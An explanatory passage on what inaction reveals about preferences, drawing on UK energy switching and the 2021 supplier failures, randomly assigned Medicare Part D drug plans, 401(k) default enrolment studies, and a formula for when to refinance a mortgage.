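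The squeeze put many suppliers out of business. *Which energy firms have gone bust and why?*, from Choose, counts 28 that collapsed in 2021, with more than 4 million customers in total. BEIS had put the number of suppliers at about 55 that July. When a supplier fails, Ofgem normally appoints another to take on its customers without asking the customers first. Most of those affected had been on cheap fixed deals, MoneySavingExpert reported, and were moved to variable tariffs at or just under the cap.

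Martin Lewis, the founder of MoneySavingExpert, reversed the usual advice and told television viewers to "do nothing". Official advice was slower to change, and MoneySavingExpert found that the government was still advising ten million people to switch, which would have cost them hundreds of pounds. On 15 December, in a written statement to Parliament, BEIS (2021) paused work on both the opt-in scheme and the opt-out test to help stabilise the market and rethink its strategy.

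Switching fell to its lowest level on record in January 2022, 80% below the level of a year earlier, according to the consultancy Cornwall Insight. In terms of the earlier model, *v*, the advantage of the best alternative, had dropped below zero for most people on default tariffs. A household that studied the market carefully that winter and stayed put as a result looked the same as one that had never considered switching. Treating the switching rate as a measure of inertia would therefore have led to the mistaken conclusion that customers had become far more passive.

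The supplier failures also made one source of evidence less useful. BEIS had hoped to learn from Ofgem's transfers of customers from failed suppliers, since these customers are switched without asking to be. Over 4 million people had now been switched this way. But staying with the new supplier that winter was little evidence that they approved, because almost no cheaper deals were available.

The price cap was due to end by the end of 2023, but in December 2024, after the call for evidence *Default energy tariffs for households*, the government committed to keeping it while reviewing its design with Ofgem. It remains in force in late 2026. A 26% rise in January 2027 will increase a typical household's annual bill by £443, to £2,166, according to Octopus Energy's *Energy prices to rise 26% in January*.

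One clear advantage of a cap over opt-out switching is that nobody needs to work out why a household has stayed. The officials who ran the 2019 interviews had begun to favour price protection for some groups, partly because it covers people without requiring them to act. But a cap doesn't keep bills low when energy itself is expensive, and BEIS had argued that it didn't address the causes of the loyalty penalty.

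### Customers who had agreed to automatic switching

Some households had already authorised a company to switch their energy deals for them. Look After My Bills' *Frequently asked questions* describes the usual arrangement, in which a customer signs up and provides their energy details, and the company moves them whenever it finds a saving, then again as each deal ends. This is a *standing authority*, a permission given in advance to make a certain kind of change. BEIS noted that the company had more than 500,000 active customers in 2021. Money to the Masses' *Look After My Bills Review* reports that the company paused energy switching once the cheap deals disappeared and it had nothing to offer customers. The review also warns that the company may overlook suppliers that pay it no commission.

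A journalist's account in loveMONEY's *Energy bills* (2021) shows what could happen to such a customer. One service moved him to Tonik Energy, which was predicted to save him £127 a year, but Tonik failed within a few months. A second service then moved him to Green to save £67 a year. Green failed after about five months, by which time he would have saved roughly £28. He ended up on a tariff close to the cap, much like someone who had never switched.

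He writes that he would have avoided both companies on a comparison site because he had never heard of them. When the switching service suggested them, that "didn't feel like such an issue", and he let the switches go through. He had chosen the service and knew which supplier it was moving him to, yet his failure to object still did not mean that he was happy with the supplier. He is only one customer writing with hindsight, and he might have been less choosy at the time than he remembers. But the households in the government's test would not have signed up for the service, so their failure to object would have been weaker evidence that they were happy with the new supplier.

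### A risk that everyone shares

Suppose an agent moves 10,000 households to a deal that should save each of them £290 a year, the average saving in BEIS's figures, but each household has a 10% chance of ending up £200 worse off instead. The expected gain is £241 per household, so switching them looks like an easy decision.

If the mishaps are unrelated, such as errors in individual bills, about 1,000 households lose money and the group as a whole gains close to £2.41 million. If the mishap is instead a single event that would affect everyone, such as a sudden change in market prices, the group has a 90% chance of gaining £2.9 million and a 10% chance of losing £2 million, with all 10,000 households losing money. The expected gain is the same, but in the bad case the agent has caused a loss for every household, with no gains to offset the losses.

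A trial is poorly suited to finding this kind of risk. Observing five thousand households for a year provides plenty of evidence about how people respond to letters, but it covers only one year in one market. If BEIS had run its test in 2020, it would probably have recorded savings for nearly every household that switched. Spreading households across several suppliers would limit the damage if one failed, but not if prices changed for all of them. Choosing tariffs mainly on price might increase the risk, since a supplier can be cheap because it has not protected itself against rising costs.

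Switching in 2021 worked out well for some households. A household that fixed its price early in the year, with a supplier that survived, kept its low rate while the cap went up. If the supplier failed, the household lost the deal and paid a rate near the cap like everyone else. A household that fixed late in the year paid more through the winter than one that had stayed on the default, although it might have recovered some of the difference once the cap rose in April.

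That neighbour came out ahead for the winter, but this isn't evidence of what they had wanted. In the earlier worked example, a client who stayed had a 31% chance of preferring the status quo. A later jump in prices benefits clients who stayed whether or not they wanted to, so the chance is still 31%. The jump does give the adviser good reason to reconsider how risky switching is.

Some customers had a relevant reason for staying and said so beforehand. One customer interviewed in 2019 had looked at a comparison site, seen "weird companies I'd never heard of", and wondered what sort of service they would offer. Now that 28 companies have failed, that concern looks more like a fair assessment of the options, though an adviser might easily have put it down to distrust and sent a reassuring letter. An adviser who had asked customers why they stayed would have heard the concern two years before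 the companies collapsed.

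## Drug plans assigned at random: whether people act when the stakes are high

Medicare Part D, the US prescription-drug programme that Heiss and colleagues studied, has for years moved some people to a new insurer unless they objected. Medicare picks the new plan at random, so some people get one that covers all their medicines and others get one that leaves several out. Researchers can therefore check whether people are more likely to act when doing nothing costs them more.

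Part D has 56 million older and disabled members, all in private plans, according to *Medicare Part D Enrollment, Premiums, and Cost Sharing in 2026* (Cubanski and Damico, 2026), published by the health-policy research organisation KFF. Of these, 13.6 million receive the low-income subsidy, which helps with premiums and drug costs. The random assignments concern the subsidised members in stand-alone drug plans, who now number about 4.2 million. Most of the others get their drug cover through a broader private health plan.

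The subsidy pays premiums up to a regional *benchmark*, the average of the premiums that insurers bid. For the poorest members, this makes some plans free. When someone on Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, turns 65, Medicare picks one of the free plans at random, writes to tell them, and enrols them in it unless they choose another before their cover starts. In the years researchers have studied, they could also switch at the start of any later month.

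For these members, the free plans differ mainly in which drugs they cover. They all charge the same for a covered drug, which in 2020 was $1.30 for a generic and $3.90 for a brand-name drug. In New York in 2009, six of the nine free plans covered the cholesterol drug Lipitor. A member who took Lipitor and was randomly assigned to one of the other three had to pay full price, take a different drug or change plans.

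### Staying in a plan that nobody chose

People have usually chosen the plan they are in, so they may stay because they still prefer it. But under random assignment, the members of each plan have, on average, the same tastes and illnesses. When most of them then stay in whichever plan they were assigned, a preference for that plan can't be the general explanation.

Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues (2023) found in *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects* that 84% of new members went into the plan Medicare had randomly assigned them. After five years, only 45% had ever made an active choice. Even among the sickest, no more than half had done so. For a smaller group in New York and Texas, the researchers knew which drugs people had taken before they turned 65. People whose assigned plan was a worse match for those drugs were not consistently more likely to make an active choice.

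Some members must have drawn the plan they would have picked anyway. With five free plans to draw from, this would happen to one person in five, and 92% of members had at least five. Since 16% opted out at the start, at least 64% (100 minus 16 minus 20) would then have accepted a plan that was not their favourite. But if three plans all cover a person's drugs, that person has hardly any reason to switch between them, so cases in which the plan was a bad match are more informative.

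### When doing nothing meant moving

Every year some free plans raise their premiums above the benchmark. Members whom Medicare had placed in such a plan get a letter in October saying they will move to another free plan on 1 January unless they opt out. Members of plans that stay below the benchmark remain where they are unless they act. Insurers submit their bids before Medicare calculates the benchmark, so whether a plan lands just above or just below it is largely luck.

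Brot-Goldberg and colleagues compared members on either side of the line. Fewer than 1% of those just below it changed plan, against about 97% of those just above it, nearly all of whom moved to the plan Medicare assigned them. Members above the line could have kept their old plan for a few dollars a month, but only about 3% did. The similar members below the line were therefore probably not strongly attached to their plans or put off by the trouble of switching, though an observer who saw only them might have concluded that they were.

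Part of the difference may come from the new premium, since people sometimes react strongly when something free starts to cost money. To check this, the researchers looked at members of the same plans who had originally chosen them. Medicare keeps these people in their plan when it starts to charge, so only the price changed for them. Their switching rate rose by about 20 percentage points, which suggests that price explains at most a quarter of the effect.

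The British officials who planned an opt-out trial expected the number of people who switched back to help show how many had liked their old tariff. Of the Americans whom Medicare moved to a different drug plan, 0.5% returned to their old plan within the year. By the officials' reasoning, this would suggest that almost everyone was content with the move.

### What a bad match cost, and who acted

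Many had good reason to be dissatisfied. Compared with similar people who stayed put, members facing reassignment had 6.4% lower drug spending, or about $213 less on a base of $3,329. These figures include the large share that Medicare paid. The drop was about as large for drugs that treat diabetes, depression, high blood pressure and asthma, and it lasted at least two years.

Medicare assigned the new plans at random, so some people got plans that fit their prescriptions much worse than others did. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues ranked the free plans open to each person by the share of that person's existing prescriptions they covered. People assigned to a plan in the worst-fitting fifth spent 12.6% less on drugs, compared with 4.3% less for everyone else who faced a move. Yet they were only 2.3 percentage points more likely to choose a plan themselves than people with the best-fitting plans,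 and about 1.5 points more likely than everyone outside the worst fifth.

The researchers then narrowed the comparison to people for whom the random assignment mattered more because the free plans differed widely in how well they covered those people's drugs.

| Members included | Fall in drug spending, worst-fitting fifth of plans | Fall in drug spending, other plans | Extra share choosing for themselves in the worst-fitting fifth |
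|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.6% | 4.3% | 1.5 points |
| Half with the most at stake | 24.9% | 4.9% | 3.4 points |
| Quarter with the most at stake | 27.6% | 5.5% | 3.4 points |
| Tenth with the most at stake | 29.8% | 8.7% | 3.7 points |

The stakes had some effect. In the bottom row's group, 7.6% of people with the worst-fitting plans chose for themselves, compared with 3.4% of those with the best-fitting plans, so a bad match more than doubled the rate. But more than 90% of the people with the worst-fitting plans still made no choice.

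### A cost to overcome, or a lapse of attention

The drug plans test whether more people attend as *v*, the advantage of switching in the earlier model, grows. More people should attend if looking into the options takes effort that they make once the likely gain is big enough. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues call such explanations "frictional", using the word more narrowly than we defined it at the start. They contrast them with "mental gaps", where people attend because of a reminder, a habit or a belief about whether they have a choice, regardless of the size of the gain.

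The two explanations imply different limits on what a person can lose. Someone who weighs the gain against a cost of $200 won't accept a loss much larger than $200. If attention doesn't depend on the gain, there is no such limit, and a person may "follow a default into oblivion." One proposal, familiar from research on pension defaults, is to make the default so unattractive that everyone chooses for themselves. This could work on people who weigh the cost, but it would only harm people who aren't paying attention.

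A cost of acting could explain the results only if it varied between people in an odd way. In the tenth with the most at stake, people in the worst-fitting plans lost $1,112 worth of drugs a year, and they could have gone back to their old plan for at most $72. The 92.4% who did nothing must have faced a cost of more than $1,040, while the 3.4% who acted even when their new plan suited them must have faced almost none. Only the remaining 4.2% could have faced a cost in between. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues find this implausible, especially since choosing among free plans with fixed charges is unusually easy for an insurance decision, but accept that they cannot rule it out.

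### People who choose one year and not the next

If choosing were very easy for a few people and very hard for nearly everyone else, we would expect the same few to choose every time, and only about 4% of people to choose on some occasions but not others.

When a drug plan closes, Medicare assigns its subsidised members to a new plan unless they choose one themselves, even if they had picked the old one. It still does this, according to KFF's *I'm receiving extra help with my Part D plan premium*. As a test, Brot-Goldberg and colleagues followed 32,852 members of 84 plans that closed, and compared how each person had joined the old plan with what they did when it ended. Of these members, 26.5% made an active choice on one occasion but not the other. Only 25.6% of those who had picked the old plan themselves also picked their next one, compared with 7.7% of those whom Medicare had placed in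 the old plan.

The researchers estimate that lasting differences between people account for about a third of the variation in attentiveness, and temporary circumstances for the other two-thirds. Age, sex, race and health together explained about 3%. At these rates, an adviser who labelled a client "engaged" because of one past decision would be wrong about the next decision three times in four.

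This test is persuasive, though it has gaps. The 4% prediction comes from a different group of members, and it assumes that choosing takes each person the same effort every year. Someone who was exhausted one autumn and rested the next would also choose only sometimes, and one plan may have mattered more to them than the other. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues reply that people would have to be tired enough, often enough, to ignore hundreds of dollars' worth of medicine. For practical purposes, that would be the same as random attention.

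What does prompt people to act is less clear. Subsidised members who chose a plan usually did so in the autumn enrolment season, when advertisements and reminders are most common, although they could have switched in any month. Being turned away at the pharmacy is hard to overlook, but it seldom led members to change plans. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues suggest that some members did not know they were allowed to switch, or that another plan might cover the drug. These members may have noticed the problem but thought they could do nothing about it.

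### Members who pay their own premiums

Heiss and colleagues excluded subsidised members and studied people who pay their own premiums. They had no lottery, so they used the two-stage model described earlier. In a 2019 version of their study, they estimated that 32% of these people were attentive each year, compared with 23% in the 2016 version.

The newer estimates also show what prompts people to pay attention to their choice of plan. A $100 rise in the old plan's yearly premium made a person 10.4 percentage points more likely to do so. When changes to the list of covered drugs added $100 to a person's costs, the likelihood rose by only 0.9 percentage points. A new illness that required expensive drugs made no clear difference, although it might have made another plan much better value. Insurers must print the premium change prominently in their annual letter, but the changes to the drug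 list are in an appendix.

These members responded to money, but mainly when they were shown the amount. Some will see this winter that staying in their present plan will cost them at least $50 a month more in 2027, according to KFF's *Many Medicare Part D Stand-Alone Drug Plan Enrollees Will See Modest Premium* (2026). Based on the 2019 estimates, an increase like that should prompt many people to compare plans, but losing coverage for a drug would prompt very few, even if it cost them just as much. Insurers therefore have a reason to raise costs where inattentive members are least likely to notice.

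The conclusions of Heiss and colleagues still depend on the two assumptions described earlier: that different facts drive looking and choosing, and that newcomers want the same things as existing members. Random assignment makes both assumptions unnecessary. In the 2019 version, the second assumption has to hold only among people who are equally able and willing to choose carefully, a quality Heiss and colleagues call "acuity". They cannot observe acuity directly, so they infer it from personal characteristics and from the choices themselves.

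Changing the assumption about switching costs greatly reduced the simulated effect of attention. In the 2016 version, everyone who was equally attentive had the same underlying switching cost, and making everyone attentive raised switching from 11% to 69%. The 2019 version lets the cost vary with acuity, and the same intervention raises switching only to 25.5%. Removing switching costs instead raises it to 28.8%. In the newer model, many of the people who rarely look also have very high switching costs, so making them look raises switching much less.

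This cost is probably not all hassle. For the quarter of people with the highest switching costs, the average is about three times the estimate from a model with no attention stage, which was already more than $1,000. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues attribute implausibly large estimates like this to researchers measuring the cost by what people give up when they stay, and assuming that people give it up knowingly.

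### Poor, elderly members and free plans

The members in the main reassignment study had an average age of nearly 77 and about four chronic conditions each, and all were poor enough to qualify for Medicaid, so choosing a plan may be unusually hard for them. Their plans were also free, so they had no bill to alert them to a bad match, whereas a household on an expensive energy tariff sees what it pays. Laboratory and survey experiments have found that people are much more attentive when the stakes are higher, but the subjects in an experiment have already been shown the decision.

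The losses are hard to value. The $1,112 is the price of drugs that people stopped taking, most of which Medicare would have paid for, and a drug may be worth less to the patient than its price. Some members will have switched to a cheaper medicine that worked equally well. If every drug in a class were a perfect substitute for the others, the fall in use would shrink to 4.8% in the worst-fitting plans and 1.2% in the rest. For the average member, 4.8% is worth roughly $170 a year, which a person could reasonably let go. This assumption is too generous, since newer antipsychotics, for example, can work better than the cheap older ones in the same class. But Brot-Goldberg and colleagues found no clear effect on other medical spending, so the harm to people's health remains uncertain.

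The data end in 2015, and the market has also changed since then. The number of free stand-alone plans open to the average subsidised member fell from 8 in 2021 to 2 in 2026, according to KFF's *How Medicare Advantage Rebates Disadvantage Medicare's Stand-Alone Drug Plan Market*. With only two plans, random assignment would give half of all members the better one, so staying put would be harmless more often than it used to be.

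### What an unclaimed gain says about the person

Even when $1,000 is at stake, a client's inaction is only weak evidence of a good reason for staying put. Among the tenth of members with the most at stake, 96.6% of those assigned a best-fitting plan did nothing, as did 92.4% of those assigned a worst-fitting plan. If an adviser knows that a member was equally likely to get either kind of plan, learning that the member did nothing raises the chance of a good match from 50% to 51%. Learning that the member made an active choice would instead raise the chance of a bad match from 50% to 69%.

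When a person forgoes a large benefit, it therefore doesn't show that they weighed it and declined. It also doesn't show that they would want the change, since some of these members may have been happy with a substitute drug. The adviser has good reason to ask, but almost no evidence of what the person would answer.

Maine relies less on inaction by assigning each subsidised member a plan that covers the drugs they have been taking. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues favour such defaults because people who never look will at least end up in a suitable plan. Ketcham and colleagues simulated a similar policy for unsubsidised members, with each person's cheapest plan as the default. It benefited more than 80% of them if opting out cost nothing, but an average opt-out cost of between $65 and $198 eliminated the gains. Matching on drugs is safer where plans are free and differ in little else. A paying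 member may care about customer service or a particular pharmacy, which can't be inferred from past prescriptions.

Medicare's rules give more weight to a past choice than the evidence supports. When a free plan starts to charge, Medicare moves the members it had placed there, but those who chose the plan themselves stay in it and pay. Cubanski and Damico report that in 2026 about 600,000 subsidised members were in stand-alone plans that were not free to them. Some presumably value a drug that the free plans don't cover. Others may have chosen the plan when it was free and not looked at it since.

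## Pension defaults: finding preferences among people who accept whatever is set

Medicare's random assignments show how rarely people leave a plan they didn't choose, but not how many would have preferred another. Researchers can make that kind of estimate for American workplace pensions. In a *401(k)* plan, employees save part of their pay for retirement with a tax advantage, and the employer often adds money of its own. Some employers make the plan opt-in for new staff, and others make it opt-out. When a company switches from one to the other, researchers can compare people hired just before and just after the change, who are similar but faced opposite defaults.

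### Automatic enrolment at one company

In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) studied a large American health care and insurance company. Before April 1998, employees who wanted to join its pension plan had to apply, choose a contribution of up to 15% of pay and divide the money among nine funds. From then on, the company enrolled all new hires automatically and put 3% of their pay into a low-risk money market fund unless they chose otherwise. It also dropped a one-year waiting period, which by itself made little difference to enrolment.

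Among employees with 3 to 15 months' service, 37% of those hired in the year before the change had joined, compared with 86% of those hired in the year after. Enrolment also varied less across pay bands, ranging from 13% to 68% before the change and from 80% to 95% after it.

About 61% of new hires accepted the whole default, saving 3% in the money market fund, a combination that only about 1% of earlier employees had picked. Madrian and Shea calculate that about 12 in 100 new hires were saving 3% but would have joined the plan without the default and chosen a different rate. Judging by what earlier employees chose, that rate would usually have been higher.

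Madrian and Shea nonetheless think that most of those enrolled wanted to save. Hardly anyone left the plan after the first month, and under the old system participation rose with length of employment. The second fact is the better evidence, because those employees had to act to join. The changes participants made are also some evidence. The share with both the default rate and the default fund fell from 92% to 57% over 15 months, while total enrolment barely moved. An employee who raises the contribution rate has looked at the plan and kept it, so these people probably wanted to be in it.

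Some employees seem to have read the default as advice. The company never automatically enrolled people hired before April 1998, so they had to pick a fund themselves. Yet those who joined the plan after automatic enrollment began were much more likely to pick the money market fund than those who joined before.

### Employees who had to answer

An employer can also avoid choosing for its staff by requiring them to choose. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, by Carroll, Choi and colleagues, describes a financial services company that did this more or less by accident. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join the 401(k). The company treated silence as a refusal but did not advertise this, and only 5% failed to reply. The form came with legally required paperwork, and the personnel department reminded people who forgot to return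 it. The company then moved to a telephone system, and new employees who did not call stayed out of the plan.

Three months after being hired, 69% of employees who had to answer were in the plan, compared with 41% of those who had to call. So 59 in every 100 employees under the telephone system had not joined, and about 28 of them would have joined if they had been asked. Interpreting their inaction as a decision not to save would have been wrong about nearly half of them. The gap narrowed to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 after three and a half, as more of the telephone group called.

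The comparison assumes that the two sets of recruits had similar tastes. The company also added loans and more funds when it changed systems, which probably made joining more attractive and hid part of the effect. A deadline could have pushed people into careless answers, but Carroll and colleagues found little sign of this. Employees who had to answer chose contribution rates much like those that similar employees reached after 30 months under the telephone system.

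A reminder might not have worked as well. Carroll and colleagues also looked at another company, where researchers had mailed a survey about retirement saving to 1,503 employees who were not in the plan. The 123 who filled it in must have thought about the subject, but 3.3% of them joined in the next four months, compared with 3.7% of those who didn't reply. The 3.3% is only four people, but there is no sign here that thinking about the pension was enough to make employees join.

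*Present bias*, the kind of discounting that can make a household keep postponing a change of tariff, would explain this. Suppose that joining takes $50 worth of effort in any month, and that each month's delay costs $10. Joining next month costs $60 in total, so joining now is better. But an employee who counts everything after today at three-quarters of its value sees that $60 as $45, and waits. The calculation is the same next month, so the employee waits again. A reminder doesn't change the calculation, but a deadline does, because it removes the option of waiting.

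An experiment in Afghanistan points to the same cause. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly assigned 949 employees of one of the country's largest private firms to different versions of a savings account linked to their salaries. Employees with a default contribution of 5% were 40 percentage points more likely to save than those with a default of zero. The employer would have had to add 50% to whatever employees saved to achieve the same effect with money alone. After testing several explanations with further treatments, the researchers attribute the effect mainly to present bias and the mental effort of thinking through different savings plans.

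Both causes are friction rather than a liking for the default. But the default also changed employees' attitudes to saving, and Blumenstock and colleagues found that it made them more likely to choose to save after the study ended. So some people who started saving because of friction may have continued because they had come to want to save.

### Counting the people a default does not move

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to learn what some employees want even when each person faces only one default. Suppose that 40% of a company's staff enrol under opt-in and 90% under opt-out. Out of 100 employees, there are three groups:

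| What the employee does | Under opt-in | Under opt-out | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrols either way | In | In | 40 |
| Stays out either way | Out | Out | 10 |
| Follows the default | Out | In | 50 |

Goldin and Reck call the 50 people in the first two rows consistent, because the default does not affect their choice. The share of them who want to enrol is:

enrolment under opt-in ÷ (enrolment under opt-in + refusals under opt-out) = 40 ÷ (40 + 10) = 80%

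The company cannot identify all of these people, since someone in the plan under opt-out may be there by choice or by default. But anyone who goes against the default is consistent, so the company can estimate the proportions from those who join under opt-in and those who refuse under opt-out.

This works only if four assumptions hold. The people observed under the two systems must be alike. The default must change what people do without changing what they want. People who would make the same choice under either default must want what they choose. Finally, there must be nobody who would choose the opposite of the default whichever way it was set.

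A few contrary employees, who reject whichever default is set, would have a limited effect on the estimate. If there were 5 in every 100, 35 people would enrol under either default and 5 would stay out under either, so the true share preferring to enrol among these 40 would be 87.5% instead of 80%. A shared mistake is more serious, because if short-sighted employees refuse to save under both defaults, the method counts this as a preference for not saving. People who act don't always get what they want, as with the British energy customers who switched to save money and ended up paying more.

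Defaults probably also change preferences, given how attitudes changed in Afghanistan. At the company Madrian and Shea studied, employees seemed to treat the default fund as advice, but those hired earlier did not shift towards the default contribution rate. Goldin and Reck take this as a sign that the decision to enrol was less affected.

### The half who follow the default

The 80% applies only to the consistent half of the staff. In the example, if none of the people who follow the default want to enrol, 40% of all employees want to, and if all of them do, the share is 90%. The enrolment figures are compatible with any share from 40% to 90%.

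Extending the 80% to everyone would be safe only if following the default were unrelated to what people want. The two may well be related, because people are more likely to act on a preference when more depends on it. Suppose that 60 employees in 100 want to enrol and 40 don't. The 60 stand to gain a lot, and two-thirds of them (40 people) would enrol under either default. The other 40 care less, and only a quarter of them (10 people) would stay out under either default. These counts are the same as before, but only 20 of the 50 people who follow the default want to be in the plan.

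Goldin and Reck applied the method to a slightly different sample of employees from Madrian and Shea's company, in which 49.1% enrolled under opt-in and 85.9% under opt-out. About 63% of these employees were consistent, and 77.7% of those wanted to enrol. Any estimate of what the other employees wanted depends on the assumptions used.

| Assumption about people who follow the default | Share of them who want to enrol | Share of all employees who want to enrol |
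|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| They want the same as consistent employees | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| They want the same as consistent employees of similar pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| Within each such group, they are the people with least at stake | 56.1% | 69.2% |

The figure in the second row is probably too high. In groups where more people chose consistently, a larger share of those people wanted to enrol, and both shares rose with pay. Among employees under 30 who earned less than $20,000, most of those who chose consistently preferred to stay out. Present bias may be part of the reason, but there was also a sensible reason to stay out. Employees could keep the company's contributions only if they stayed with the company for two years, and the groups least keen to enrol were those whose members tended to leave sooner.

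The last two rows also allow a rough estimate for an adviser who knows only that an employee did nothing. Under opt-in, 50.9% of employees stayed out, and 20% to 26% of all employees stayed out although they wanted to be in. An employee who had not joined therefore had a 40% to 51% chance of wanting to. Under opt-out, an employee who had stayed in had an 81% to 87% chance of wanting to be there. The adviser could fairly safely assume that this employee wanted to be enrolled, but mainly because 69% to 75% of all employees did, whatever they had done.

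### Which default does least harm

Even an employer that knew exactly what its staff wanted might not know which default to set. In *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015) found that almost any default contribution rate could be the best one, depending on why people stick with defaults and how one judges their welfare.

The total harm from a default is the loss to people who stay with something that doesn't suit them, plus the real cost to people who opt out. That real cost can be smaller than people's behaviour suggests. They may act as if opting out costs them $200 because it would take up a day they value at $200, or because they dread or put off a task that would take only five minutes. Enrolment figures show how large a cost people act on, but not how much of it is real.

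Suppose 100 employees all act as if opting out costs $200. Sixty of them want to save 6% of their pay and would lose $500 if they stayed at zero. The other 40 want to save nothing and would lose $150 if they stayed at 6%.

If the default is 6%, nobody opts out. The 40 people who would rather not save lose $150 each by staying, which is less than the $200 cost of opting out, so the total harm is $6,000. If the default is zero, the 60 savers opt out because they would otherwise lose $500 each. If the $200 cost is real, they lose $12,000 in total, and the 6% default is better. If the cost is imagined, they lose nothing by opting out and everyone gets the savings rate they want, so the zero default is better.

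| Why people stay with a default | Harm with a 6% default | Harm with a zero default |
|---|---|---|
| Opting out really costs $200 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| Opting out costs nothing, but people act as if it costs $200 | $6,000 | $0 |
| People pay no attention | $6,000 | $30,000 |

Employees behave identically in the first two rows, so the employer could not tell which one applied from any amount of enrolment data. In the bottom row, employees are like the Medicare members who ignored even very bad matches, so nobody leaves the zero default and the 60 savers lose $500 each.

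Bernheim and colleagues find reasonably robust support in their models for two default contributions: the highest that the employer will match, and zero. They therefore do not conclude that the choice of default is arbitrary. The support for zero is more surprising, because automatic enrolment is usually meant to move people off a zero default.

Carroll and colleagues take a middle position: they treat the effort of opting out as real, but they treat present bias as a mistake. In their model, each employee waits for a day when opting out is easy, and those with present bias wait too long. Requiring a choice works best when employees procrastinate a lot and want very different things. A default is better when they want similar things, or when they know less than the employer does. Carroll and colleagues therefore suggest asking people how much they want to save but giving them a default fund.

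### Smaller effects over a career

American law now requires most 401(k) plans set up since the end of 2022 to enrol employees automatically and raise their contributions over time unless they opt out. The long-run effect on saving may be much smaller than early enrolment figures suggested. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine companies that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases or both between 2005 and 2011. It compared 62,430 people hired in the year after each change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

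A calculation in the style of the early research, based on employees' first year and assuming that 85% accept automatic increases, gives an average gain in saving of 2.6% of income. The gain fell to 0.6% of income when Choi and colleagues followed employees for longer and allowed for job changes and withdrawals. For someone earning $50,000, this is $300 a year instead of $1,300. Automatic enrolment alone also added 0.6% of income, and automatic increases added only 0.2% at companies that already enrolled people automatically.

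Part of the shortfall arose because people under opt-in caught up by raising their contributions faster than people whom the company had enrolled, much as the employees who had to call eventually joined Carroll's plan. Choi and colleagues cite the economist Choukhmane, who studied 46 other plans and found that, among people who stayed with their employer, automatic enrolment stopped adding to total contributions after the first year. Many of those who had not joined at first were evidently willing to join but slow to do so.

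Choukhmane's model explains this delay with a switching cost of only $250, far below the earliest Medicare estimate of more than $1,000. New employees who might soon leave and forfeit the employer's contributions have little reason to hurry. In plans run by the investment company Vanguard, 42% of new employees had left within two years, and their next employer's default might start them again at a low rate.

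Employees were also much less willing to accept automatic increases than earlier research had suggested. In a wider group of 21 plans, only 43% of employees had their contributions go up on the first scheduled date, and 29% on the third. The earlier figure of 85% came from a study that mostly counted people who had not yet opted out before the first increase was due, so it treated silence as acceptance while there was still time to object. The rate varies, and Vanguard reports about 60% for its own plans. Even using Vanguard's rates, Choi and colleagues found gains of only about 1% of income where companies had introduced automatic increases.

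Nine companies is a small sample, but withdrawals are large elsewhere too. In the companies studied, employees who left took out 42% of their 401(k) balances in cash. Some may have needed the money, and others may never have wanted to lock it away. But when a balance is below $1,000, the employer can close the account and pay it out unless the employee gives other instructions. An employee could therefore join the plan, save for a few months and receive the whole balance in cash without making a decision.

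## Mortgages: telling a sensible wait from neglect

A homeowner who puts off getting a cheaper mortgage may be right to wait, even when the saving would more than cover the fees, whereas an employee who puts off joining a pension usually loses a little each month. Most American home loans fix the interest rate for 30 years. If market rates fall, the borrower can *refinance* by taking out a new loan at the lower rate to pay off the old one. But refinancing can cost thousands of dollars, and rates may fall further next year.

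### What waiting is worth

A household that owes $250,000 at 6% could refinance at 5.5% for $4,500 in fees. This would save it $1,250 in the first year. Later savings are worth less because the household may move and because repayments and inflation shrink the debt. Under the assumptions below, the total savings are worth about $6,300 today, or $1,800 more than the fees.

Now suppose that in a year the market rate will be either 4.5% or 6.5%, with equal chances. If the household waits, and refinances only if the rate drops, its expected gain is about $6,000. If it refinances now, and again if the rate drops, its expected gain is about $5,200. Waiting is better because the household can still get the larger saving from a lower rate, and would pay the fees only once.

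Agarwal, Driscoll and Laibson (2008), in *Optimal Mortgage Refinancing*, derived a formula for when to stop waiting. The borrower should refinance once the market rate is below the old rate by at least *x*:

*x* = [φ + W(−e^(−φ))] ÷ ψ

ψ = √(2(ρ + λ)) ÷ σ

φ = 1 + ψ(ρ + λ) × (κ/M) ÷ (1 − τ)

Here κ is the cost of refinancing, M is the amount owed, and τ is the tax rate at which the borrower deducts interest. The discount rate is ρ, and λ is the yearly rate at which the debt is expected to shrink through moving, repayment and inflation. σ is volatility, or how much mortgage rates typically move in a year. W is the Lambert function, which is standard in mathematical software. W(z) is the number w for which w × e^w = z. Under this formula, the borrower should wait for a bigger fall in rates if fees are large relative to the loan, rates are volatile, or the loan is likely to end soon.

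For the household above, κ/M is 0.018. Agarwal and colleagues set ρ at 5%, σ at 1.09 percentage points and λ at 14.7%, which includes a 10% chance of moving each year. If the household gets no tax deduction, ψ is about 57.6, φ is about 1.204 and the W term is about −0.489. The threshold is therefore 0.715 ÷ 57.6, or 1.24 percentage points, and the household should wait until the rate on new loans falls to about 4.76%. At that rate, the savings are worth about $15,800. Of this, $4,500 covers the fees and the other $11,300 makes up for exchanging the old option to refinance for a less valuable new one.

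The threshold varies a lot between borrowers. The table gives Agarwal and colleagues' results for people who deduct interest at a 28% tax rate. Unless otherwise noted, fees are $2,000 plus 1% of the loan, and the borrower expects to move in about ten years.

| Borrower | Fall in rate needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Owes $250,000 | 1.39 |
| Owes $1,000,000 | 1.07 |
| Owes $100,000 | 1.93 |
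| Owes $250,000, expects to move in about five years | 1.61 |
| Owes $250,000, pays only $1,000 in fees | 0.66 |

None of the 25 leading advice books and websites that Agarwal and colleagues checked mentioned the value of waiting. Most told readers to refinance once the savings would cover the fees, which in the worked example happens when rates have fallen by only 0.35 points. An agent following that advice would wrongly see neglect in any household that waited while the fall was between 0.35 and 1.24 points.

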